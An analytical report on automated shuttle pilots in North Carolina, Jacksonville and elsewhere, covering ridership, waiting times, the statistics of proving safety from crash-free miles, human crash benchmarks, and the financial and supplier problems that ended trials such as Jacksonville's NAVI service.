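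*First in Flight, First in Automation* (Cregger, Mahavier and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 7% of surveyed riders at the Wright Brothers Memorial used the shuttle purely to reach a destination, while another 32% used it both to reach a destination and for the experience. More than 94% wanted to see more driverless shuttles in national parks. That is encouraging for a visitor attraction, but most of these people would never need the shuttle to get to work.

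The total may also understate interest, because pandemic rules limited the Wright Brothers shuttle to five passengers from one household, or three from different ones. The service was also unreliable. Bad weather stopped it, the team suspended it to deal with safety concerns at a pedestrian crossing, and a battery fault put it out of action for a week while a replacement cable came from France. A week without service would be a bigger problem for commuters than for tourists, who can walk to the monument.

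The European project CityMobil2 carried 60,000 passengers and drove 26,000 km, or about 2.3 passengers per kilometre. A rough comparison, with distance estimated as trips multiplied by route length, gives about 1.7 at the Wright Brothers Memorial, 1.4 in Cary and 0.2 in Charlotte. The European demonstrations were also new and short, so curiosity may have raised their figure too. The Charlotte shuttle averaged 6.2 mph (10 km/h), the same as CityMobil2's vehicles years earlier, though the two projects may have measured speed differently.

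### Slower than walking

Two miles takes 10 minutes at 12 mph, the maximum speed NHTSA allowed in North Carolina. It takes 20 minutes at 6 mph, about what the shuttles averaged, and 40 minutes on foot at 3 mph. The shuttle is much faster than walking on these figures, but they don't include the time spent waiting for it.

The Charlotte shuttle made 825 trips in 625 hours, or one about every 45 minutes. At its average speed, the 2.2-mile route should have taken 21 minutes. The shuttle probably spent the rest of the time waiting at stops, giving way to ordinary buses and dealing with faults. If the trips were evenly spaced, a passenger arriving at random would wait about 23 minutes on average.

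| Two-mile trip | Travel time | With a 5-minute wait | With a 23-minute wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuttle at 12 mph | 10 min | 15 min | 33 min |
| Shuttle at 6 mph | 20 min | 25 min | 43 min |
| Walking at 3 mph | 40 min | No wait | No wait |

At 6 mph, riding saves ten minutes per mile compared with walking. To make up for a 23-minute wait, a passenger would have to ride 2.3 miles, which is longer than the entire route. At 12 mph, that distance falls to about 1.5 miles. Cutting the wait to five minutes would reduce it to half a mile even at 6 mph, so extra shuttles would have helped passengers more than faster ones, though each would have needed its own attendant. UNC Charlotte showed the shuttle's position in its transit app, which let people wait indoors but did not shorten the wait.

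Only 56% of passengers surveyed in Charlotte thought the shuttle reached their stop within a reasonable time. One wrote that the ride home took 30 minutes, compared with five on the regular shuttle.

Many of the causes were precautions that make sense individually. Beep set a speed limit for each stretch of road, within the 12 mph maximum. The detour around an unprotected left turn included a U-turn at a car park, and a rider complained that it made them late for class. Beep also took the shuttle out of service when its battery fell to 40%, because the shuttle could shut down and lose its steering at 20% to 35%. Dropping any of these precautions might have been dangerous, but together they produced a service that most people on campus had little reason to use.

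NCDOT argues that measures of success should account for the technology's limitations when comparing it with ordinary transit. That is a fair standard for learning what a prototype can do but a poor one for deciding whether to expand a service, because passengers will compare the shuttle with the bus. UNC Charlotte was a good place to make that comparison because ordinary shuttles served the same destinations. NCDOT found that the automated shuttle offered no advantage in time or connections.

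A shuttle service that few people use produces less evidence about safety. An empty shuttle cannot injure a passenger, so a service's injury record may look better as ridership falls. In Charlotte, at least 260 of the 825 trips ran empty, because there were only 565 passengers in all. Attendants there never deployed the wheelchair ramp in 23 weeks of service, while attendants at the Wright Brothers Memorial deployed it 193 times in 13 weeks.

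## How much a trial can prove about readiness

Collisions were rare in the shuttle trials, so many sponsors could report a clean or nearly clean safety record. The strength of this evidence depends largely on how far the shuttles drove, and most did not drive far. The UNC Charlotte shuttle, for example, covered about 1,800 miles in five months.

### The rule of three

If an event has not happened in n miles, its rate is below about 3/n per mile, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

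The 3 comes from a calculation. Suppose a shuttle averages r collisions per mile, and every mile carries the same independent risk. The probability of driving n miles without a collision is then about e^(−rn), which is about 5% when rn is 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, the shuttle would complete n miles without a collision less than 5% of the time, so a statistician working at 95% confidence rejects those rates.

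A trial without a collision gives an upper limit on a shuttle's crash rate, not an estimate of it. A shuttle that crashes every 50,000 miles on average has a two-in-three chance of finishing a 20,000-mile trial without a collision. Its record would then match that of a shuttle that never crashes.

Jacksonville, Florida, has one of the longer records. Its transportation authority opened NAVI, a permanent automated service, on 30 June 2025. Metro Magazine's *Florida's JTA Marks One Year NAVI Anniversary* (2026) reports that in its first year NAVI carried more than 15,200 passengers and drove more than 61,000 miles in automated mode, without a safety incident "caused by the autonomous driving system". Dividing 3 by 61,000 gives an upper limit on the rate of about one such incident per 20,300 miles.

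To show a rate below one incident per 500,000 miles, the authority would need 1.5 million miles without an incident, which would take about 25 years at the first year's pace. A single incident would raise the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7, and the requirement to 2.4 million miles, or 39 years. A fleet ten times as large could cover the 1.5 million miles in two and a half years, but the authority would have to put that fleet on the road before it had the evidence.

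The calculation also assumes that the risk per mile stays constant. Over 25 years an operator would replace every vehicle and change the software many times. Strictly speaking, the count should start again after each change that affects how the shuttle drives. A shuttle on a set route also passes the same junctions thousands of times, so its record is good evidence about ordinary days there but weak evidence about any other street.

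### Choosing a human benchmark

A limit of one incident per 20,300 miles means little unless we know how often human drivers crash in similar conditions. US national statistics are a poor guide to this. According to the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute's page *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023), they include only crashes reported to the police, and the mileage data do not separate city streets from motorways.

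UMTRI and its partners therefore studied human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco from 2016 to 2018, over 5.6 million miles, leaving out some faster roads, such as those with limits above 35 mph. Cruise, a robotaxi company that belonged to General Motors, helped with the study and stood to benefit from a high human crash rate, but the data are unusually well suited to low-speed urban driving. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* reports that the drivers had one crash per 15,414 miles, counting even minor contacts, and one crash with a meaningful risk of injury per 85,027 miles.

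A second benchmark comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that human drivers in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways. That is one per 246,000 miles, so a target of one per 500,000 would be about half the human rate.

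| Human benchmark | Rate | Event-free miles needed to show a rate at least as low | Time at Jacksonville's pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any crash, San Francisco | One per 15,400 miles | 46,000 | 9 months |
| Any crash mainly caused by the driver, San Francisco | One per 30,800 miles | 92,000 | 18 months |
| Crash with a meaningful risk of injury, San Francisco | One per 85,000 miles | 255,000 | 4 years |
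| Police-reported crash, four urban areas | One per 246,000 miles | 740,000 | 12 years |

Jacksonville's 61,000 miles are too few for the second row, which is the fairer comparison because the authority counted only incidents that the driving system caused. They do seem to be enough for the first row. The second row uses Cruise's rough assumption that human drivers are mainly responsible for half of the crashes they are in.

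Counting only crashes caused by the automated vehicle can greatly reduce the total. Teoh and colleagues examined 159 crashes of Level 4 vehicles that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, and judged the automated vehicle the likely main contributor in only 23. Such a count would have left out about six in seven of these crashes. It would also have excluded the 2017 Las Vegas collision, even though a horn within reach might have prevented it.

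Benchmarks do not transfer easily between places. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues found in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* that the human rate of injury crashes on freeways was nearly 3.5 times as high in Atlanta as in Phoenix. San Francisco's streets are also harder to drive than most shuttle routes, so a careful person driving at 12 mph around a business park would probably crash less often than drivers in San Francisco. For most shuttles, the best comparison would be an ordinary bus or van on the same street. A single bus route has too few crashes in a year for a reliable rate, but a transit agency could combine several years of records from similar routes.

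A fleet's crash rate should be compared with that of human drivers in the same unit. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, points out that the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. An operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it should use the higher figure. If it used the lower one, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would look about 70% worse than they do.

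### Why supervised miles do not measure unsupervised safety

When an attendant is on board, the collision rate reflects the combined performance of the shuttle and the attendant. The shuttle alone could have a much higher rate, and a clean record doesn't show how much higher.

Suppose an attendant intervenes once every 5 miles, which is similar to the rate of disengagements in North Carolina, and one in 1,000 of those interventions prevents a collision. Without the attendant, the shuttle would have a collision every 5,000 miles, about three times as often as the ride-hail drivers in San Francisco had a crash of any kind. Over 61,000 miles, the attendant would intervene 12,200 times and prevent about 12 collisions, and the sponsor would truthfully report that no collisions occurred.

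The answer depends almost entirely on the 0.1% share, which is an assumption. At 1%, the shuttle would have a collision every 500 miles, and at 0.01%, every 50,000 miles. A sponsor can try to measure the share by replaying each intervention from the logs, as Navya did after the collision in central Tokyo, and classifying the outcomes. Engineers were already doing this with test cars a decade ago.

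Reviewers can quickly discover that a shuttle is dangerous by classifying interventions. In the hypothetical case, they could expect to find the first prevented collision after about 5,000 miles, or one month at Jacksonville's pace. Proving that a shuttle is safe this way takes much longer. To show that the shuttle alone would have fewer than one collision per 500,000 miles, reviewers would need to show that fewer than one intervention in 100,000 prevented a collision. By the rule of three, that takes 300,000 interventions with no prevented collisions. At one intervention every 5 miles, this is again 1.5 million miles.

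Supervised and driverless mileage should therefore stay separate. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) makes this distinction. Waymo's system had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by then, most of them with a trained operator in the driver's seat. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 64 of the 89 Waymo crashes that people might have reported to the police happened in driverless operation. The crash rate includes only those 64 because Waymo publishes its driverless mileage but not its supervised mileage.

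### The mileage problem

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on cars meant to drive anywhere, is an early and widely known statement of the problem. It begins with the exact formula behind the rule of three. If R is the probability of getting through a mile without a failure and C is the desired confidence, the required number of failure-free miles is ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

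In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have a death rate no higher than that, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a service at Jacksonville's pace would take about 4,500 years.

That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a developer would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. For reported crashes, which are far more common, the same test would take 65 million miles. Safer cars are harder to assess this way because they produce fewer failures to count. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not simply "drive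 their way to safety" before release, and recommended other kinds of testing, along with pilot studies and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

Their calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. A safety researcher objects to this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing list discussion from December 2025. The researcher argues that any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence in advance, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. The answer is still sobering, because confidence after the driving depends heavily on what the developer could justify before it.

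Suppose, for example, that a shuttle is either good, with one incident per million miles, or mediocre, with one per 200,000. The good shuttle has a 94% chance of completing a year's 61,000 miles without an incident, and the mediocre one has a 74% chance. After an incident-free year, a sponsor who began with even odds would be 56% confident that the shuttle was good. A sponsor who began 90% confident, perhaps because of thorough testing beforehand, would be 92% confident. The year would change either sponsor's confidence only a little, though it would be much better at exposing a shuttle that crashed every 5,000 miles.

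### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo has now driven roughly the mileage that once looked out of reach. Its own analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with human drivers in the same places, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Among common crash types, the improvement was smallest for front-to-rear collisions, with 48% fewer injury crashes. These collisions are a particular concern for shuttles that stop suddenly.

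Waymo itself states most of the limits of this analysis. The analysis covers only surface streets, because the cars had driven few miles on freeways, and 271 million miles are too few for Waymo to analyse deaths separately. It combines many software versions, so it gives no separate result for the current one. The human benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although people crash more often late at night. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police data leave out vehicles that nothing touched. This kind of count would therefore miss a shuttle that braked sharply and made two cars behind it collide with each other.

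Teoh and colleagues independently checked the earlier part of the record. They read reports of 977 incidents involving Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, removed those that were not real crashes on public roads in automated mode, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% below the human rate. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which helps explain the low number of injuries but not the low number of crashes.

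Both analyses found that Waymo's cars crash less often than people, but they used very different estimates of how often people crash. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS researchers' figure is 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most and adds an estimate for unreported crashes, whereas the researchers used police reports from the wider urban area. Waymo's advantage is large enough that it holds against either benchmark. A shuttle trial with a less decisive result might pass against one and fail against the other, so its sponsor should choose the benchmark before seeing the results.

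Beating the average driver is also a modest standard, as Teoh and colleagues point out, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Their results apply only to Waymo, since no other company publishes the necessary mileage data. They do not apply to shuttles, which use different sensors and software and run on different roads.

Waymo's record matters to shuttle sponsors mostly because the company drove nearly all of its driverless miles after it had decided to remove the driver. In 2020, when its public driverless service in Phoenix began, Waymo drove only about 74,000 driverless miles there, not much more than Jacksonville's first-year total. Even with no crashes, those miles could have shown only that the crash rate was below one per 25,000 miles. Waymo must therefore have based its decision on something other than its driverless record.

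### Evidence that needs fewer miles

Hazard analysis can begin before a vehicle moves. The international standard ISO 21448 covers dangers from an automated system that works as designed but whose design is not good enough for the situation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard's steps. Engineers list harmful behaviours, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and look for the conditions that could trigger each behaviour. They then test known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and keep monitoring after release.

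One of the standard's examples is a car that brakes when it should not. The hazards include collisions from behind and falls by people inside, which is how a passenger was injured in Columbus in 2020. Engineers can identify these hazards by analysis before a trial begins. They can't use that analysis to predict how often the car will brake unnecessarily, but they will know to count hard stops from the first day of the trial.

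Scenario tests can supply some of the missing numbers. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes estimating the risk from each scenario by multiplying its frequency, the probability that the vehicle crashes in it, and the severity of the crash. Adding the results across all scenarios in the operating domain gives the total risk.

Track tests require fewer miles than road trials because testers can create the dangerous moment on purpose. Suppose a cyclist cuts in front of the shuttle once every 500 miles. If testers stage 3,000 varied versions of this and the shuttle never hits the dummy, the rule of three puts the chance of a collision below one in 1,000 per encounter, with 95% confidence. That is fewer than one such collision per 500,000 miles of service. The shuttle would have to drive 1.5 million miles on the road to meet 3,000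 such cyclists, but testers could complete 3,000 runs on a track in 50 days, at 60 runs a day.

The saving depends on the testers knowing how often cyclists really cut in, and on the staged cyclists behaving like real ones. The result also covers only one kind of danger. If a route has 20 such scenarios, each with a limit of one collision per 500,000 miles, the limits add up to one collision per 25,000 miles.

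Simulation allows many more runs. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Such results depend on how accurately the simulation represents real conditions. Tall grass, insects and exhaust fumes all made real shuttles stop, and a simulated shuttle route that left them out would not reproduce those stops.

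No list of test scenarios is complete. Few planners in Las Vegas, for example, would have thought to include a truck reversing into an exit-only alley. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed many ways to reduce road testing and found none that could replace it entirely, partly because engineers need it to discover situations they have not imagined. Supervised miles help engineers find such situations, even though they cannot measure the shuttle's unsupervised crash rate. If attendants still report a new kind of difficulty every week, the list is not ready to support a decision about removing the attendants.

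### Release criteria and safety cases

In 2025 Waymo described how it combines such evidence. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that the industry has no consensus on how to establish readiness. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before a release. They include:

- hazard analysis and cybersecurity
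- collision avoidance in staged conflicts, compared with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the danger
- predicted collision rates, based partly on simulating how near misses could have ended
- compliance with traffic rules and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists
- improper stops, slow driving and vehicles that staff have to retrieve
- monitoring after release, with the power to suspend the service

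Many shuttles would struggle to meet a readiness criterion based on improper stops. Waymo sets target rates for the delays its cars cause to other vehicles and for trips they cannot finish. Shuttle operators recorded similar problems, but mostly as a nuisance and without setting a limit in advance.

At Waymo, specialists report on each method, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. No single criterion is enough for approval. The company sets its targets before each review, which makes it harder to relax them after a disappointing result. But Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets, so outsiders can see what Waymo measures but can't tell what results it would accept.

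Regulators have not settled the safety targets. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426 both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. Only the EU regulation ties the acceptance criteria to the system's operating domain.

Engineers have several ways to turn this definition into a test. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a "positive risk balance", which requires the automated system to cause injuries less often than human drivers at every level of severity. Another principle requires a new system to be at least as good as the one it replaces. A shuttle that is safer than the average car but less safe than the bus it replaced might pass the first test and fail the second.

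A safety case puts the evidence into an argument that others can check. One claim might be that a shuttle can pass a school crossing without an attendant on board. The sponsor would support it with track tests using child-sized dummies, replays of every intervention at the crossing, and a count of how often children step out there. If nobody had made the count, reviewers could see that it was missing before the attendant was removed.

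Each row of the following table lists evidence on a different question, so a strong result in one row cannot make up for a missing result in another.

| Question | Evidence that can help answer it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often do the shuttle and attendant together have a collision on this route? | Supervised miles and a local benchmark | Hides what the attendant prevented |
| What would have happened without the attendant? | Classified interventions, replayed from the logs | Depends on realistic replays |
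| Can the shuttle handle a known danger? | Scenario tests on a track and in simulation | Covers only the scenarios tested |
| What else could go wrong? | Hazard analysis | Does not show how often |
| Are there dangers that nobody has listed? | The rate at which new ones appear on the road | Slow to reveal rare ones |
| Does the evidence support the decision? | A safety case and independent review | Reviewers need access to the data |
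| Was the prediction right? | Driverless miles | Available only after the attendant has left |

Independent review is the hardest of these to arrange. The people who write and check Waymo's safety case did not develop the methods, but they work for the company. The IIHS researchers were outsiders, and they could calculate a crash rate only because Waymo had chosen to publish its mileage. When researchers studied a shuttle pilot for older and disabled people, the manufacturer refused to release its operating data. A city can avoid this by making access to the data a condition of the contract.

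Some uncertainty will remain when the attendant leaves, however good the evidence. Waymo limits the consequences by releasing new software gradually and capping its fleet's mileage. Suppose a sponsor's evidence suggests that a shuttle without an attendant would have at most one collision per 20,000 miles. A cap of 2,000 miles would keep the chance of any collision to about 10%. If the shuttle drove those miles without a collision, the sponsor could conclude from the rule of three only that the rate was below one per 670 miles. The capped run therefore adds little statistical proof, but it limits the harm while staff check whether the shuttle behaves as earlier tests predicted.

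## Why trials ended

A crash or an injury stopped the service in a few cases. Trials also ended because the money ran out, the maker went out of business or hardly anyone rode the shuttle, so an early closure does not necessarily mean that the shuttle was unsafe. Several trials ended for more than one of these reasons.

| Cause | How it ends a trial | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned end | The agreed period runs out | CityMobil2's demonstrations, which lasted a few months each |
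| Safety event | A crash or injury leads to a halt | Linden, Columbus, 2020 |
| Supplier failure | Nobody is left to support the shuttle | Toronto, 2022 |
| Technical trouble | The shuttle cannot cope with its surroundings | Treasure Island, San Francisco, 2023 |
| Low use | Too few people ride to justify the service | CAVForth, Scotland, 2025 |
| Lost funding | The sponsor can no longer pay | Jacksonville, pause due in January 2027 |

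The planned end of a trial does not show how well the vehicle performed. US permissions for imported shuttles had expiry dates, so a trial there could run without faults and still have to close.

The other labels are less clear-cut than they look in a table. The Linden service stopped after a passenger's fall, but the pandemic and the closure of the company that supplied its attendants then helped keep it shut. One way to separate such causes is to ask whether the service would have continued without each one. Without the fall, Linden's shuttles would probably still have stopped carrying passengers within weeks.

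### Whitby and Toronto

The two Ontario trials used shuttles from the same maker, Local Motors, and ended within a week of each other. The Whitby shuttle crashed on 16 December 2021 while in manual mode, and Local Motors went out of business in January. Yakub reports that the municipality terminated the Whitby trial, whose future had been uncertain since the crash, on 2 February 2022. Without a manufacturer to maintain it, the shuttle probably could not have returned to service even if the crash investigation had cleared everyone involved.

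Toronto's trial ended before the service opened to passengers. The city had hired Local Motors in 2020 to link the West Rouge neighbourhood with a commuter railway station, and planned to open a free service in 2021. According to the City of Toronto (2022), the opening was delayed while the project team kept evaluating the shuttle's performance. The team tested it for two months in autumn 2021, in mixed traffic and in rain and snow. On 28 January 2022, a month before the planned end date, the city and its two transit partners called off the on-road trial.

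The trial ended for several reasons, including that Local Motors could no longer provide technical support and that Ontario's transport ministry had suspended its approval because of the Whitby crash. The city called that crash "unrelated", and it had happened in another town, but the ministry had a fair reason to hold back another shuttle from the same maker until it knew why the first had left the road.

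After the Whitby crash, Toronto needed to regain its approval, and when Local Motors closed, the city lost its supplier. Either problem would have been enough to end the trial. Even without them, the trial had little time left. On the day of the crash, the team was still testing, with 74 days remaining before the planned end. Of Toronto's problems, the repeated delay reflects most directly on the shuttle, because it began before the crash and the closure.

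### Dependence on suppliers

If a bus maker closes, a transit agency can usually keep its buses running for years because other garages can repair them. A shuttle operator has fewer options because it may need the maker to update the software, change the map, diagnose faults and supply parts. The Wright Brothers pilot project, for example, waited a week for a cable.

A shuttle maker's insolvency does not have to end a trial if someone keeps providing that support. In early 2023 a French court put Navya into receivership, in which an insolvent company keeps trading while administrators look for a rescue. The vehicle maker Gaussin and the Japanese electronics company Macnica took over the business that April. North Carolina's pilot in Cary, which used a Navya shuttle, ran from March to June, so it carried passengers throughout the takeover. The same shuttle then went to Charlotte.

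North Carolina had already changed suppliers. Its first pilot stopped on 25 February 2020, the day NHTSA suspended passenger service on EasyMile's shuttles. The state used an EasyMile shuttle again in 2021 but cancelled its contract with the company, and in 2023 it worked with Beep, using a Navya vehicle. The programme continued, but the change of vehicle and operator is one reason its falling disengagement figures are poor evidence of progress.

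A healthy supplier can also decide to leave the market, as Jacksonville found out.

### Too few passengers

Low ridership ended CAVForth, a Scottish service that used much more capable vehicles than most shuttle trials did. The bus company Stagecoach ran full-size automated buses, with a safety driver at the wheel, on a 14-mile route between Fife and the edge of Edinburgh. The service opened in May 2023, and Stagecoach withdrew it in February 2025.

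These buses could travel at up to 50 mph, so the slow driving that made Charlotte's shuttle unattractive cannot explain the empty seats. Passengers decide whether to take a bus based on where it goes, how often it comes and what else is available. Automation improves none of these directly. It could eventually pay for more frequent buses by reducing staff costs, but not while a driver is still on board.

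### Jacksonville's NAVI

The Jacksonville Transportation Authority in Florida went further than most sponsors by opening its NAVI shuttle service on 30 June 2025 as a permanent service rather than a trial. The shuttles run on weekdays from 7 am to 7 pm over a 3.5-mile downtown route, mostly along Bay Street. The service cost $65 million to start. Federal and state grants covered $25.5 million, and local money covered the rest.

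METRO Magazine describes a fleet of 14 electric Ford vans, each with up to nine passenger seats and an automated driving system from the British company Oxa. An attendant sits in the driver's seat. Jacksonville Today (2025) reported that in October 2025, ten vans were in service at a time and served 12 stops.

NAVI was also the first phase of a larger plan, the Ultimate Urban Circulator. In the second phase, JTA would spend about $240 million rebuilding the Skyway, the city's elevated people-mover, for automated shuttles. A third phase, estimated at $95 million, would extend the network to surrounding neighbourhoods.

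#### Ridership and the disputed staff rides

About 15,200 people rode NAVI in its first year, roughly 61 per weekday, or one passenger every two hours for each van in service. JTA had projected 280 a day by 2035.

| Period | Fare | Riders per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025, the peak | Free | 1,924 |
| September 2025 | Free | 1,797 |
| November 2025 | $1.75 | 819 |
| January to June 2026 | Free | About 1,170 on average |

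*JTA fare cuts came amid budget shortfall, lower NAVI ridership* (Lister, 2026) reports that JTA introduced the fare on 1 October and dropped it on 15 December. The fare probably drove some people away, since ridership was higher again in the first half of 2026. But ridership did not return to the level of the previous summer, so free rides were evidently not enough to fill the vans. *‘Ready to pull the plug’* (Action News Jax, 2026) reports that ridership fell roughly 15% from NAVI's first six months to its second, even though JTA charged a fare for part of the first period and none of the second.

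The fare brought in very little money anyway. At $1.75 each, November's riders would have paid JTA about $1,430 in total.

The summer figures may also be too high. In August 2025, JTA emailed its staff asking them to ride NAVI during working hours because "we are in dire need of riders". According to the Jacksonville Daily Record's *Duval DOGE probes ‘disappointing’ ridership numbers for autonomous shuttle system* (2025), more than 50 employees, consultants and interns signed up for two-and-a-half-hour shifts, totalling 840 paid hours. Nat Ford, then JTA's chief executive, told city councillors that these were "ambassadors" who introduced passengers to the service and answered questions. Ford had used the same approach at transit agencies in other cities.

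Ambassadors are a reasonable way to launch an unfamiliar service, but agencies should leave them out of ridership counts. The 840 hours amount to 336 shifts. If JTA counted each ambassador once per shift, they would make up about 5% of the 6,500 riders it reported up to the end of October. If it counted them again every half-hour, they would make up about a quarter. Some of the drop in ridership after September could therefore be due to fewer of these staff riding.

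#### What a ride cost

Dividing the $65 million start-up cost by the 15,200 first-year rides gives about $4,280 per ride. This figure is misleading because it assigns the whole investment to one year, while vans, equipment and buildings last longer. It also leaves out JTA's costs of running the service.

A better guide to the running cost is the amount JTA expects to save by pausing NAVI, about $487,000 a month.

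| Measure | Calculation | Cost per ride |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start-up cost charged to the first year | $65 million ÷ 15,200 rides | $4,280 |
| Start-up cost spread over ten years at first-year ridership | $65 million ÷ 152,000 rides | $430 |
| Running cost at first-year ridership | $487,000 ÷ 1,267 rides a month | $384 |
| Running cost at the 2035 projection | $487,000 ÷ 5,830 rides a month | $84 |

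The third row agrees well with an analysis by *The Florida Times-Union*, which put JTA's cost at $370 per passenger. The estimate assumes that the expected saving equals the running cost. It may be too low, because JTA had already planned to save $1.72 million by running a van every 12 minutes instead of every seven.

The last row is more damaging than the $4,280 figure because even if JTA reached its projection, each ride would cost about $84 to provide, not counting start-up money. Removing the attendants would lower this cost, but JTA would still be running vans all day for a few passengers an hour.

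#### How the money ran out

NAVI had financial problems early. It carried passengers for only three months of the financial year that ended in September 2025. JTA overspent its budget by $18.99 million that year. Action News Jax's *City audit* (2026) attributes about $10 million of this to Connexion, JTA's service for disabled passengers, and $7 million to NAVI's operating costs.

JTA's income then fell. By May 2026 the agency expected to lose about $10.5 million in sales tax revenue that year and faced a projected budget deficit of $17.5 million the next. *JTA cutting services, increasing fares to make up for projected budget deficit* (Lister, 2026) reports that JTA's board voted to eliminate five bus routes, run NAVI and some other routes less often, and charge $1 for a NAVI ride.

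These cuts were not enough. Ford had announced that he would resign in January 2027, but in August 2026 the board named Cleveland Ferguson interim chief executive. According to Jacksonville Today's *JTA* (2026), Ferguson said "everything is on the table" for the $247 million set aside for expansion. In September the projected shortfall reached $39 million, and JTA announced it would suspend both NAVI and the Skyway. *JTA receives subpoena from Florida Attorney General amid $40M budget shortfall* (Minor, 2026) reported that JTA expected more than 150 layoffs.

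The date for NAVI is 1 January 2027, according to a News4JAX report quoted in thelakelander's forum thread *Let’s Get Back to the Basics at JTA* (2026). The report quotes Ferguson as saying that the vans will "revert to manual operation" because the driving software is about to expire. Wilson (2026), in *Is America's 'First Autonomous Transit System' Really Dead?*, describes a suspension of operations. A suspended service would not need drivers, however, so JTA may still run the vans in some form.

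Florida's attorney general has since subpoenaed JTA's financial documents, including its statements on NAVI ridership, which matter for state funding. In November, local prosecutors issued a separate criminal subpoena. Action News Jax's *JTA Shakeup* (2026) reports that the second subpoena concerns bonuses and spending on corporate credit cards. Neither subpoena is a finding of wrongdoing, but the attorney general's could show how many of NAVI's riders were staff.

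#### The software supplier's exit

JTA had known for almost a year that it might lose its software. In November 2025 its main contractor, the construction company Balfour Beatty, told JTA that Oxa was leaving passenger transport to concentrate on industrial vehicles and would end its service at the end of 2026.

JTA and Balfour Beatty disagreed about who was responsible. Ford told councillors that the contractor had to provide NAVI for five years and that the city would pay nothing extra for a replacement. A Balfour Beatty spokesperson told Action News Jax (*Software issue could put the brakes on self-driving function of NAVI shuttles*) that the company had delivered the project and met all its obligations, and that the vehicle operator was responsible for maintaining the software. Ford named possible replacements but said switching could take up to six months, with people driving the vans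 in the meantime.

Lack of money and lack of software therefore both contributed to the end of JTA's service. Without the software, more money would have left JTA with an expensive fleet of nine-seat vans with human drivers. Even if it had the software, JTA would still have needed to cut something, and a service with 61 passengers a day would have been an obvious candidate.

JTA did not include safety among its reasons, and Metro Magazine reported no safety incident caused by the driving system in NAVI's first year. But one rider told Action News Jax that the van was "very bumpy" when driving itself and smoother when a person drove.

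#### The agency's case and its critics

JTA argued that councillors were judging NAVI too early. Ford said the ridership projection depended on new buildings downtown, including a hotel, a museum and a university campus, which had taken longer than expected. Mayor Donna Deegan made the same argument and predicted that people would find the vans easier than parking. On this view, low ridership in the first year was a result of delays in redeveloping downtown, and council member Raul Arias suggested questioning the people responsible for redevelopment instead.

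Supporters also pointed to jobs. The German company Holon, which makes automated shuttles, had agreed to build a $100 million factory in Jacksonville, and officials credited NAVI with helping to attract it. The factory would be a real benefit if it opens, but a city could pursue that kind of industrial policy without running ten vans all day.

Ford's third argument was that NAVI cost less than $20 million per mile, while a streetcar or light rail line would cost $500 million to $1 billion per mile. But cost per passenger matters much more than cost per mile, and buses are a more useful comparison than rail. Ford told councillors that buses were the alternative if the wider network was not built, and an ordinary bus could use the same existing street as NAVI without a new driving system.

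The critics agreed that NAVI was poor value but disagreed about what should replace it. Council member Rory Diamond wanted to spend the expansion money on roads and on credits for residents to use with companies such as Uber and Waymo. Council member Jimmy Peluso wanted rail. Diamond, a Republican, and Peluso, a Democrat, rarely agree, according to the Jacksonville Daily Record's *Autonomous NAVI transportation system could face dead end* (2025). Diamond's case for ride credits is strong for NAVI's existing passengers, since a taxi over the whole 3.5-mile route would cost a small fraction of $384. It is weaker for a whole city, because thousands of taxis take up far more road than buses carrying the same number of people.

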